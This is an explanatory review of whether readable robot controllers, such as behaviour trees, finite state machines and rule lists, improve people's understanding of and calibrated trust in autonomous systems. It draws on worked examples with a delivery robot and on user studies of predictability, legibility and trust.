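# Whether Explicit Control Structure Makes Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trusted

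## What is an explicit control structure, and what do transparency and trust mean here?

Every autonomous system, from a warehouse robot to a character in a computer game, needs a mechanism that picks its next action. An explicit control structure is a mechanism of this kind that people can read, such as a tree of conditions and actions, a diagram of states or a ranked list of rules. Engineers adopted these structures largely because they can build, test and reuse them piece by piece. Behaviour trees, one widely used form, began in the games industry for that reason. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) lists later uses in autonomous trucks at Scania, factory robots and the home robot Jibo. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes humanoid robots that now run on them.

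Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, want robot controllers to be readable so that engineers can debug them and people working nearby can understand what the robot is about to do. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, call behaviour trees a promising tool for transparent robots, but warn that non-experts may not find them easy to interpret. Experiments can test whether readable controllers help people understand robots.

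The word "itself" in the definition matters because a readable model can describe a controller without controlling the robot. A neural network policy also maps sensor readings to actions, but it does so through numerical weights set by training. An engineer can print every weight and still not find a line that corresponds to "recharge when the battery is low". One common remedy is a surrogate model, a readable model fitted to the network's inputs and outputs to imitate it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network in 95 of 100 recorded cases. In the other five, its account of the decision is false, and a reader who sees only the surrogate cannot tell which five. A behaviour tree can be either the controller or a surrogate, and Love and colleagues note that several research groups have learned trees as surrogates for opaque controllers. An engineer can tell which one a tree is by editing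 it, because the robot's behaviour changes only if the tree is the controller.

### How a behaviour tree chooses an action

In the standard formulation of behaviour trees that Colledanchise and Ögren give, the root sends out ticks at a set frequency, and each tick travels down the branches from left to right. A node does its work only when a tick reaches it. It then returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent, where Running means that the work is still under way.

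The tree interacts with the world through its leaves, which are condition nodes and action nodes. A condition node checks whether something is true and immediately returns Success or Failure, never Running. An action node carries out a command and returns Running while it works, Success when it finishes, and Failure if it cannot finish.

The branching nodes determine which leaves get ticked. A sequence node ("do this, then this") ticks its children in order until one returns Failure or Running, then returns that value itself. It returns Success only when every child has succeeded. A fallback node ("try this, or else this") ticks its children in order until one returns Success or Running, then returns that value. It returns Failure only when every child has failed. The usual set also includes parallel nodes, which tick all their children together, and decorators, which alter the result of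 a single child, for instance by swapping Success and Failure.

Consider a robot that carries parcels from a shelf to customers:

```
Root (fallback)
├─ Recharge (sequence)
│   ├─ Battery below 30%?
│   └─ Charge
├─ Deliver (sequence)
│   ├─ Holding parcel?
│   ├─ Go to customer
│   └─ Put down parcel
└─ Fetch (sequence)
    ├─ Go to shelf
    └─ Pick up parcel
```

When the battery is at 80% and the gripper is empty, the root first ticks Recharge, whose first child, "Battery below 30%?", returns Failure. Recharge is a sequence, so it also returns Failure, without ticking Charge. The root then ticks Deliver, which fails because "Holding parcel?" returns Failure. Finally, the root ticks Fetch, whose first child, Go to shelf, starts the robot moving toward the shelf and returns Running. Fetch passes Running up to the root.

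Later, before the robot reaches the shelf, the battery falls to 25%. Now "Battery below 30%?" returns Success, the tick goes on to Charge, and Charge returns Running. The root fallback stops at the first child that returns Running, so neither Deliver nor Fetch receives a tick. Go to shelf was still active and has to stop. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) specifies that when a child of a reactive fallback returns Running, the fallback halts any later child that is still active. The order of the branches and the fresh check at every tick produce the interruption, so the tree needs no separate rule for interrupting fetching when the battery is low.

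Because the tree keeps re-checking the battery, the condition fails once the charge climbs back to 30%, so the robot leaves the charger and soon has to return. A designer can prevent this by using a sequence with memory, which does not re-check a child that has already succeeded until the whole sequence finishes. The robot would then stay at the charger until Charge returned Success. Colledanchise and Ögren also point out that a tree does not show exactly when an action counts as having succeeded. While the robot is picking up a parcel, each tick passes through Go to shelf again, and only the code inside that node determines whether it returns Success because the robot is already there.

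### The same robot in other forms

A finite state machine describes the robot as a set of states joined by transitions. With one state per action, there are five: Charge, Go to shelf, Pick up parcel, Go to customer and Put down parcel. The robot is always in exactly one state and stays there until an event triggers a transition. To let a low battery interrupt any other action, the designer needs a transition into Charge from each of the other four states, and transitions out of Charge that depend on whether the gripper is full. Iovino and colleagues work through the recharging case for a robot arm on wheels and also find that the behaviour tree needs one extra subtree at the front, while the state machine needs a transition from every other state. In principle, each form can express any behaviour the other can.

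A reactive plan is a ranked set of goals, each with a trigger, in which a higher-ranked goal can interrupt a lower one. The delivery robot's top goal would be to keep its battery charged, with "below 30%" as the trigger. Its second goal would be to deliver a parcel it already holds, and its third would be to fetch a new one. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) observe that such a plan may make thousands of calls a minute to its elements. That is too many for a spoken commentary, which is one reason they favour a graphical display.

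Rule hierarchies are flatter still. In a teleo-reactive program, a format that Nils Nilsson introduced in 1994, the controller scans a list from the top and carries out the action beside the first condition that holds:

```
Battery below 30%               → Charge
Holding parcel and at customer  → Put down parcel
Holding parcel                  → Go to customer
At shelf                        → Pick up parcel
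Otherwise                       → Go to shelf
```

The subsumption architecture, influential in robotics in the late 1980s and 1990s, ranks whole controllers in a similar way. They all run in parallel, and the highest-ranked one that signals for control drives the motors.

These forms look nearly the same on the page, but they can behave differently when something goes wrong. Suppose a pallet blocks the charging dock, so Charge fails. In the tree, Recharge then returns Failure and the root fallback moves on to the next branch, which sends the robot out to work on a low battery. The rule list has no return values, so its top rule keeps firing as long as the battery is low. A reader who takes both to mean "charging comes first" is therefore right only about the list.

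### Transparency, understanding and trust

"Transparency" has several meanings in robotics. Theodorou and colleagues found writers using it to mean honesty about a robot being a machine, reports of how reliable the robot is, and alerts when it behaves unexpectedly. They prefer a broader sense, a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision making. Two narrower terms are useful here. Structural transparency is access to the logic a system uses to select its actions. Behavioural transparency is an observer's ability to tell what the system is doing and predict what it will do. A person can have either one without the other.

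Experiments on whether transparency helps record at least six different outcomes.

| Outcome | What the researcher records | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mental model | Whether a person's account of how the system decides is right | "What could make it break off a delivery?" |
| Simulation | How often a person correctly works out what the system will do in a given case | "Battery at 25%, parcel in the gripper: what does it do now?" |
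| Felt understanding | The person's own rating | "I understand how this robot chooses its actions" |
| Trust | A rating of the attitude that the system will perform as needed | "I can count on this robot to deliver" |
| Reliance | What the person does | Hands over the parcel, or carries it |
| Calibrated trust | How well trust follows reliability from case to case | High for trips the robot completes, low for trips it abandons |

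The evidence suggests that these measure different things, so a good result on one can't stand in for the rest. Even the two that seem closest, predicting what a system will do and describing how it decides, can give different results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw line plots with a highlighted region that marked, more or less correctly, what a simulated AI had based its classification on. They practised on 20 plots with feedback and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more. In an exploratory analysis, some of those who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern as the one the AI used. The same could happen with a robot. Someone who believes that the delivery robot recharges after every third trip, when it actually recharges once its battery is low, may predict its behaviour perfectly for a week, until a long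 trip drains the battery sooner.

People's sense that they understand a system is an even weaker guide to whether they do. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a questionnaire on how predictable a system feels and tested it on 200 users of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt but did not help people predict it. Making the program more random worsened their predictions but did not change how predictable it felt. People who found the program more predictable did tend to predict it better, but higher trust went with less accurate predictions.

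People can get better at predicting what a robot will do without reporting more confidence or trust. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted what it would do next. When the robot gave no signal, about 14% of answers were right, roughly what guessing among the six options would give. When it leaned or crouched before moving, about 44% were right. Average confidence fell from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and trust did not change significantly, so a researcher who had collected only these ratings would have missed the improvement. These were online videos, and people standing next to the robot might react differently.

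Trust also differs from reliance. Much of this literature uses Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue that explainable-AI (XAI) research has confused the two, and that this may be why its findings on transparency and trust conflict. They compare two experiments. Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with a machine's prediction, called that trust, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire and found that revealing an algorithm's inner workings improved comprehension but did not change trust. The results do not contradict each other, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured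 trust. People can also rely on something they do not trust much. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teaching staff more than AI systems but turned to the AI more, because social barriers made the staff harder to approach.

Unlike the other five outcomes, calibrated trust can't be measured with a single reading. It depends on how a person's trust relates to the system's reliability, so a researcher has to measure both, in cases where the system does well and cases where it does badly. Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, gives the example of a vehicle that drives well on highways and poorly in cities. A passenger who trusts it equally in both places will trust it too much in cities or too little on highways. Yet much research still measures trust with a single global rating, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*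 (2026). Calibration also gets confused with appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This happens because researchers largely measure the two in the same way, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out.

A global rating of trust can mislead. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people trusted an AI more with the type of explanation that left them worse at catching its errors. They judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded some percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The 65 participants who received explanations saw two kinds. One listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could reason from them as if from a rule, and the other showed four similar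 plates. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 out of 5 with the rule-like explanations and 3.44 with the example plates. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with the rule-like explanations, compared with 63% with the example plates.

### The claim under test

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out how explanation is supposed to work. Good and satisfying explanations give the user a good mental model, and the good mental model produces appropriate trust and better performance. They offer this as a hypothesis. Applied to explicit control structures, it becomes a claim with three links:

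1. The structure is readable. People who see the tree, diagram or rule list can follow correctly how it selects an action.
2. Reading it improves understanding, so that people describe and predict the system better than they would have without it.
3. Better understanding improves trust in the right cases, raising it where the system is reliable and lowering it where it is not.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Readability depends largely on who is reading. Colledanchise and Ögren call behaviour trees human readable because of their tree shape and modularity, and the benefit they have in mind is cheaper development and debugging, so their claim is about engineers. Iovino and colleagues define readability as how easily an operator can understand and debug the robot's behaviour just by looking at the structure, and admit that this is hard to quantify and often subjective.

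Many studies relate to whether understanding a system leads people to trust it, but far fewer test this directly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations raised people's ratings of both their own understanding and their trust. Results like these are equally compatible with calibrated trust and with people trusting every system a little more, including those they should doubt.

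The structure alone is also unlikely to show how far a system should be trusted. Lee and See, whose scheme Sanneman applies to robots, distinguish three bases for trust: a system's purpose, the process by which it works, and its performance. A behaviour tree gives information almost entirely about process. A reader can see from it that the delivery robot will go to the shelf when it has charge and no parcel. But the tree doesn't show whether the gripper drops one parcel in ten, so even someone who has read every node needs the robot's track record to know how far to trust "Pick up parcel".

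## How does seeing a system's structure differ from being able to predict its behaviour?

The argument for structural transparency is that the structure causes the behaviour. Someone who traces a tick through the delivery robot's tree to Charge follows the same steps that made the robot start charging. The tree therefore can't misrepresent the decision the way a spoken explanation or a surrogate model can.

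Theodorou and colleagues use this point against systems that only report trouble, such as a robot studied by Kim and Hinds that alerted its user when it detected that its own behaviour was unexpected. A robot may not detect its own misbehaviour, so the alerts may only put a second black box in front of the first. A developer who can inspect the decision making directly can see which action the robot is selecting and why, even when the robot has detected nothing wrong.

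Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, argue that a readable tree also makes a robot predictable. In their proposed test, the robot is in an empty room with an observer who has a representation of its controller. The observer should be able to predict the robot's response to any stimulus without knowing what happened earlier. A plain behaviour tree passes because every tick starts again at the root and depends only on the current input, a property they call reactiveness. If passing this test were enough, structural transparency would also bring behavioural transparency.

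The case for behavioural transparency starts with what people near a robot need to know. A customer waiting in a corridor needs to know whether the robot will stop in front of her or drive past, not whether a tree or a neural network produces the movement. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, quote C. A. Miller's definition of transparency as "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". Technical detail may not help the customer. Theodorou and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and others in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information about inputs such as sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning.

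A structure can also be complete, accurate and useless for prediction. Biggar and colleagues imagine a behaviour tree that plays Pac-Man perfectly because it has a separate branch with the best move for each possible state of the game. The tree would pass their test in principle, but nobody could build or read it. Even a robot that sees only a 5 × 5 grid of squares, each in one of five states, can receive 5²⁵ (about 300 quadrillion) different inputs.

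### A sensible rule that keeps the robot from its work

People can also mispredict what a small tree will do. The delivery robot leaves its charger when the battery reaches 30%, as described earlier, and this can stop it from working at all. Most people would not expect this from the tree's first branch, because they would read it as "if the battery is low, charge" and assume that the robot stays on the charger until the battery is full.

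Suppose that the robot uses one percentage point of charge every 20 metres and that the shelf is 50 metres from the dock. After 20 metres the battery is at 29%, so the condition succeeds, and Charge takes over and drives the robot back. It arrives at 28%, charges to 30% and leaves again. The robot keeps travelling the same 20 metres and never reaches the shelf, even though it does exactly what the tree prescribes at every tick.

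A reader can work out from the tree which action runs at a given battery level with the gripper full or empty. That is enough to pass the empty-room test. To predict what the robot will do over an afternoon, the reader must also know how each action changes the battery and the gripper, information the tree does not contain, and work through the tree again after every change.

Biggar and colleagues describe the same fault in a tree with a 10% battery threshold, which makes a robot flip rapidly between charging and working. Engineers call this chattering. *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (Biggar and Shames, 2024) traces the problem to symmetry. The designer wants a low battery to interrupt work, but the same check also lets a slightly fuller battery interrupt charging.

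The sequence with memory mentioned earlier repairs the delivery robot's tree:

```
Recharge (sequence with memory)
├─ Battery below 30%?
└─ Charge      (returns Success at 100%)
```

The robot now leaves with a full battery and can drive about 1,400 metres before it has to return.

Other repairs differ in how much of the rule a reader can see in the tree. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) has a tree with the same 30% threshold and a second condition that checks whether the battery is already charging, so the robot waits until the battery is full. Colledanchise and Ögren put the rule inside a single action node called Guarantee Power Supply, which returns Success above 20% when the robot is away from the charger, but only at 100% when it is at the charger. A reader of the drawn tree sees the node's name but neither of these numbers.

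Repairs that rely on memory can make a robot's behaviour more sensible, but they make its next action harder to predict from its current state. One that Biggar and colleagues examine adds a variable, "recharging", which becomes true when charging starts and false when the battery is full. With the battery at 60% and the gripper empty, the robot goes to the shelf under the faulty tree, but under the repaired tree it may instead keep charging, depending on a variable that an observer cannot see. Biggar and colleagues prefer to put a small state machine above the tree, with charging as one of its states, so that the rules for starting and stopping are explicit. Prediction is easier when the memory leaves a visible trace, since anyone who sees the robot on its dock can guess that it is charging.

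### Two conditions in the wrong order

Iovino and colleagues give an example in which the order of two conditions decides whether a robot ever finishes its task. The robot has to put a cube on a delivery table. A planner builds the tree backwards from that goal. It lists what must be true before the robot can put the cube down, and attaches to each condition an action that makes it true. In simplified form, the faulty tree looks like this:

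```
Deliver cube (sequence)
├─ At delivery table?   if not: drive to the table
├─ Cube in hand?        if not: drive to the cube, pick it up
└─ Put cube down
```

The robot drives to the table, so the first condition succeeds. Its gripper is empty, so the second condition fails and the robot sets off for the cube. As soon as it moves away, the first condition fails and the robot turns back to the table. The robot repeats this loop forever unless someone limits the number of ticks.

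Swapping the first two lines solves the problem, because the robot then picks up the cube first and keeps it in its gripper on the way to the table. Iovino and colleagues have the planner put the conditions in the same order as the actions in the plan. The fault is easy to miss because "at the table and holding the cube" means the same in English whichever half comes first, while in a sequence node the order changes what the robot does.

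An experienced engineer might notice either fault at once. The examples show that a person can understand every node and still predict the system's behaviour wrongly, but none of these papers tested readers, so they don't show how often this happens.

### What the drawing leaves out

Predictions can also fail because of things the tree doesn't show, such as the code inside its action nodes. Biggar and Shames discuss a textbook tree in which a robot opens a door, passes through it and closes it in one sequence. On the next tick after the door closes, the sequence starts again with "open door". If that node works by checking whether the door is open, the robot will open it again. If the node works differently, the robot may carry on with its task, even though the drawing of the tree is the same. Behaviour is even harder to predict from the drawing when an action node contains a learned network.

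A robot's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Biggar and colleagues describe a robot that follows a wall through a grid, sensing only the squares near it. When it goes through a passage, the squares around it on the far side look exactly as they did before it entered, so the same rule sends it back through, over and over. In a building without that passage, the same controller might work for years. A reader would need both the controller and the floor plan to foresee the loop.

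Sensors also make behaviour harder to predict from the tree, because a condition node checks a reading that can be wrong. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) describes a robot with the familiar 30% threshold and software that checks safety requirements while the robot runs. One requirement is that the battery level never falls below 20%, and the software checks this using the value that the condition node receives. If the gauge stuck at 60%, the condition and the safety check would both pass until the battery ran out, and someone following the tree would still predict a delivery.

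Watching a robot does not show which structure controls it. Iovino and colleagues gave a robot the same skills under a behaviour tree and under a state machine, and it behaved much the same under both. They ran the comparison in simulation and then on a real two-armed mobile robot. Two robots can therefore be equally predictable to a bystander even if an engineer finds one of their controllers much easier to read.

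### When added memory separates shape from behaviour

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, prove how much a tree can do with and without memory. They treat a controller as a function *f* that takes the whole history of inputs and returns an action. A controller is reactive if only the latest input matters:

*f*(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = *r*(xₙ)

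Plain behaviour trees, decision trees and teleo-reactive programs can each produce every reactive behaviour, but no other kind. Finite state machines can do more, because their current state carries information about earlier inputs. For example, a plain tree can't make a robot charge at 60% battery if it has been charging and work at 60% if it has been working, unless the tree's inputs distinguish the two cases.

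A tree catches up once it has a variable that it can read and change. The proof gives a recipe for turning any state machine into such a tree. Number the machine's states, store the number of the current state in a variable *v*, and give each state its own branch. For the five-state version of the delivery robot, the result is:

```
Root (fallback)
├─ v = 1?  → Charge, and update v
├─ v = 2?  → Go to shelf, and update v
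├─ v = 3?  → Pick up parcel, and update v
├─ v = 4?  → Go to customer, and update v
└─ v = 5?  → Put down parcel, and update v
```

This tree does everything the state machine does, and each line is easy to read, but its shape no longer reflects the robot's behaviour. In the original tree, the order of the branches set the priorities, with charging first. Here the order makes no difference. No branch makes sense on its own, and the drawing does not show which action can follow which, because that information is hidden in "update v". In the state machine, the arrows between states show it directly.

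Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1960s, when Böhm and Jacopini proved that any program can do without jumps between lines if it has extra variables. Donald Knuth objected that a program converted in this way had "actually lost all the structure". Biggar and colleagues apply the same lesson to robots, concluding that if a robot needs the behaviour of a state machine, its designer should usually draw one.

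Biggar and colleagues prove that adding sequences with memory, like the one that repaired the charging, lets a tree do more than a plain tree but less than a state machine. They consider the result more readable than a tree with a free variable. Unlike their theorems about what a tree can do, their claims about readability rest on defining it as a close match between how a controller looks and what it does, and they did not test these claims on readers.

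### Predicting a robot without seeing its controller

People can also predict a robot well without knowing anything about its controller. The four-legged robot described earlier became easier to predict through posture alone.

Research on robot motion divides behavioural transparency into two parts. Motion is legible if an observer who sees the start of a movement can tell what its goal is. It is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would have expected that movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, model both as inferences by an observer who assumes that the robot moves efficiently. For legibility, the inference follows Bayes' rule:

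P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

A path counts as likely for a goal if it wastes little effort on the way there. A legible path makes the true goal highly probable as early as possible.

Suppose two customers stand side by side at the end of a hall and the delivery robot is heading for the one on the left. The predictable path is a straight line, but for most of the way that line could lead to either customer. If the robot swings out to the left early, both customers can soon tell whom it is approaching, although someone who already knew the goal would find the detour odd. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their model's prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict in this way.

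Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a movement could stray from what an observer would expect. In studies with novice users, more exaggerated movements were easier to interpret within that limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested legible and predictable motion in a task that people and a robot carried out together. The results suggested that such motion improved task performance and raised ratings such as trust or comfort.

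An opaque controller can produce legible motion. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, that does this with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a system that lets an operator adjust how legible the motion is. At its highest setting, it matched the best existing methods, but only in simulated reaching tasks without human observers. The evidence that people understand legible motion therefore comes mainly from the earlier studies, which planned movements by mathematical optimisation. That evidence should also apply to diffusion models, because a path looks the same to a bystander whichever program produced it.

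Legible motion reveals the goal that the robot is pursuing now, but not what would make it give that goal up. A customer can see that the delivery robot is coming towards her, but she cannot tell from its path that its battery is at 30% and it is about to turn around. Someone with the tree and a battery reading could predict the turn.

### What people report when a robot becomes more transparent

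Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether explanation, legibility and predictability have separate effects on people, though their main aim was to build a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems. In their first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot heading to its charging station. The stories independently varied how well the robot explained its behaviour, how legible that behaviour was and how predictable it was, each at a low or high level. Participants then rated how transparent the robot was and how much they trusted and accepted it.

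The answers about transparency fell into three groups, which the researchers named illegibility, explainability and predictability. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a change accounts for after setting aside the other influences. All the effects were statistically significant.

| What the story changed | Overall transparency | Illegibility items | Explainability items | Predictability items |
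|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Legibility | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Better explanations had a larger effect on how predictable the robot seemed than more predictable behaviour did. The difference may partly reflect how strongly each story changed each feature, so the results do not establish a general ranking of the three features. They do suggest that when people rate how predictable a robot is, their answers partly reflect how well it explained itself.

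Trust followed a similar pattern. All three changes affected trust in the robot's performance, but only explainability and legibility affected moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity.

The second experiment used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with 901 people who answered in English, German or Italian. Each person saw either a low-transparency or a high-transparency version. The high-transparency version raised perceived transparency by about two standard deviations, trust in the robot's performance by 0.73 and moral trust by 0.38. It also increased acceptance and reduced anxiety.

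These effects on what people felt are substantial. Neither experiment asked anyone to predict what the robot would do, and in the second, people rated its predictability after watching it reach its goal. The researchers varied how the robot behaved and explained itself, but did not test whether reading its controller would have helped. They did not compare reliable and unreliable robots either, so an unreliable robot might have gained just as much trust.

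## Are behaviour trees easier to read than state machines?

Access to a robot's controller can only help people who can read it, and papers on behaviour trees often assume that most people can. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2020) cautiously express this common view, writing that users appreciate a "purportedly easy-to-understand hierarchical structure". The obvious comparison is with finite state machines, which engineers have used for longer and industry still prefers.

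So far the evidence doesn't clearly favour either form. Most developers who use behaviour trees say they make a robot's decisions easier to understand, but a controlled experiment with less experienced people found little difference.

### Counting nodes and lines

Iovino and colleagues compare behaviour trees and state machines by size. They count graphical elements, meaning nodes and connecting lines, and work out how the total grows with M, the number of actions the robot can carry out. They decided against a user study, arguing that it would have to be large and that its results would depend heavily on the users' expertise and the robot's task.

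Their trees come from the planner described earlier, which pairs each action with a condition. A fallback node joins each pair, and sequence nodes put the pairs in order. Iovino and colleagues assume one sequence for every two actions, so a robot with ten actions needs:

```
10 actions + 10 conditions + 10 fallbacks + 5 sequences = 35 nodes
35 nodes + 34 connecting lines                          = 69 elements
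```

The state machine in the comparison has to recover from failures as the tree does. It therefore has a selector, an extra state that checks the situation and decides where to resume. With ten action states and a final "success", that makes 12 nodes. They need 42 transitions:

- 11 loops that keep the robot in its current state while work continues
- 10 from the actions to the selector, for failures
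- 10 from the selector back to the actions
- 10 from each action to the next, with the last leading to success
- 1 from the selector to success

The total is 54 elements, but this machine has no action like the delivery robot's charging, which can interrupt all the others. Iovino and colleagues call the state for such an action fully connected. Each fully connected state needs a transition from each of the other nine action states, and the formula counts these extra transitions separately, as T.

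They also count a hierarchical state machine, in which states can contain smaller machines. Their version copies the tree exactly, turning every node into a small machine with its own entrance and exits for Running, Success and Failure.

| Controller | All graphical elements | With M = 10 | Active elements | With M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | 7M − 1 | 69 | 3.5M | 35 |
| Fault-tolerant state machine | 5M + 4 + T | 54 + T | 5M + 4 + T | 54 + T |
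| Hierarchical machine that mimics the tree | 36M − 3 | 357 | 29M − 3 | 287 |

Active elements are the ones a designer can manipulate. In a tree these are only the nodes, while in a state machine the designer also has to program every transition. The tree therefore always has fewer active elements, but this count reflects how hard a controller is to edit more than how hard it is to read.

When every element is counted, whether the tree or the ordinary state machine is smaller depends on T, the number of fully connected states, which represent actions that can interrupt any other. With no such states, the machine has 54 elements and the tree has 69. One raises the machine's count to 63 and two raise it to 72, making the tree smaller. With two, the tree stays smaller however many actions are added, because a machine with M actions has 5M + 4 + 2(M − 1) = 7M + 2 elements, always three more than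 the tree.

Iovino and colleagues also built five pairs of controllers for a robot that fetches cubes:

| Task | Tree: all elements | Tree: active elements | State machine: all elements, all of them active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 27 | 14 | 24 |
| The same, with recharging | 35 | 18 | 32 |
| The same, with recharging and docking | 41 | 21 | 38 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, then dock | 153 | 77 | 114 |
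| The same, with recharging | 159 | 80 | 140 |

The tree has more elements than the state machine in every pair, but it is easier to extend. Adding recharging to the five-cube controller took 6 changes in the tree and 26 in the state machine.

### What the counts miss

Some lines in a diagram are much harder to follow than others, and a simple count of lines doesn't capture this. The lines of a behaviour tree run from parent to child and can be drawn without crossing, whereas transitions in a state machine often cross, and do so more as the machine grows. Iovino and colleagues left all 115 transitions out of their drawing of the largest state machine to keep it readable.

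Repetition also affects how hard a tree is to read. The five-cube tree has 153 elements largely because it repeats much the same branch for each cube. A reader who understands the first cube's branch has little left to learn from the other four, and an engineer can collapse each of them into a single node.

A drawing may also be small because it leaves out some of the logic. For a robot with five actions, the formula predicts a tree of 34 elements. The delivery robot's original tree has 21, partly because it leaves checks such as "At the shelf?" to the code inside its actions. A tree's size also depends on how it was designed. Iovino and colleagues show a tree for fetching one cube, of the kind an evolutionary algorithm could produce, that has 17 elements, while the planner's tree has 27. The matching state machine has 24, so the design method can determine whether the tree is larger or smaller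 than the state machine.

The figure of 357 for the hierarchical machine also needs careful interpretation. It is for a node-by-node translation of a tree, which few engineers would draw by hand, so it is weak evidence about hierarchical state machines whose designers group the states for clarity.

### Finding the next action

Iovino and colleagues also argue that state machines are easier to follow for an operator supervising a running robot. The arrows leaving the current state show every action that could come next. In a tree, each tick starts again at the root and may end at any action, so the operator has to understand ticks to follow the robot. Iovino and colleagues expect this to take more training, although software can help by colouring the nodes as they run.

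Suppose the delivery robot is on its way to a customer. In a state machine, one arrow from "Go to customer" leads to "Put down parcel" and another to "Charge". The behaviour tree has no line from "Go to customer" to "Charge", so readers can tell that charging may come next only if they know that the tree checks the Recharge branch first on every tick.

The argument works best for simple state machines. In the fault-tolerant design that Iovino and colleagues use for their counts, every failed action leads to the selector, which has an arrow to every action. To predict which arrow the robot will take, the reader has to know the conditions on all of them.

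The arrows in a state machine also don't show which of two interruptions takes priority. Suppose the delivery robot has an emergency stop, and an emergency occurs just as the battery runs low. Two arrows leave the current state, and the code inside that state determines which one the robot follows. To reverse the priority, an engineer has to edit every state. In the behaviour tree, the branch further to the left takes priority, so the engineer only has to swap the two branches.

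When Biggar and colleagues call trees readable, they mean for a different task, that of working out the robot's action from its current readings alone, as in the empty-room test. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that "our powers to visualize processes evolving in time are relatively poorly developed". A plain tree lets the reader consider one decision at a time.

Behaviour trees are therefore well suited to working out what the robot will do given certain sensor readings, and state machines to working out what it can do after its current state. People may find one form easier to read because they more often ask the kind of question it suits.

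A tree loses its advantage when its conditions depend on the past, as in the tree that stores a state number. Even the wording of a condition can introduce this dependence. Biggar and colleagues compare a robot that walks through a door "if door open" with one that does so "if have opened door". When the second robot meets an open door, a reader can't tell what it will do without knowing who opened it.

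### What developers report

*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on developers' experience of using behaviour trees, based on a three-month project at an automotive company in Sweden and a survey of 34 practitioners. The manuscript is still under review, so the results may change.

At the company, a researcher visited once a week and worked with a safety expert and an industrial researcher, neither of whom knew behaviour trees. The company's existing software planned sequences of actions and ran them through state machines. The safety expert had found the logic behind these sequences hard to follow, which made risks difficult to assess and discuss with other teams. The group used a behaviour tree to program a robot arm that picks up and places items. The safety expert found trees easier to understand than the old system, but harder to start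 programming with.

The comparison was uneven. The team had no picture of its state machines because the old software's graphical display had become obsolete, whereas the tree came with Groot, a program for drawing trees and watching them run. The participants also arranged the tree themselves, while a planner had generated the old sequences. A clear drawing of a state machine they had designed themselves might have helped them just as much.

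The survey reached more people, and their answers were mostly favourable. Ghzouli and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and a robotics forum and excluded five people who had never used a behaviour tree. Of those who answered, 79% agreed that trees make decision logic easier to read and understand, and 3% disagreed. Asked separately how trees had affected people's understanding of what the robot does and how it decides, 72% reported an improvement, 17% no effect and 10% harm.

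The 10% were three people, whose reasons included that other people know state machines better and that ticks take time to grasp. One respondent wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain" but still thought the benefits of trees outweighed this. Many who reported an improvement said seeing the logic laid out helped them understand why the robot switched from one function to another.

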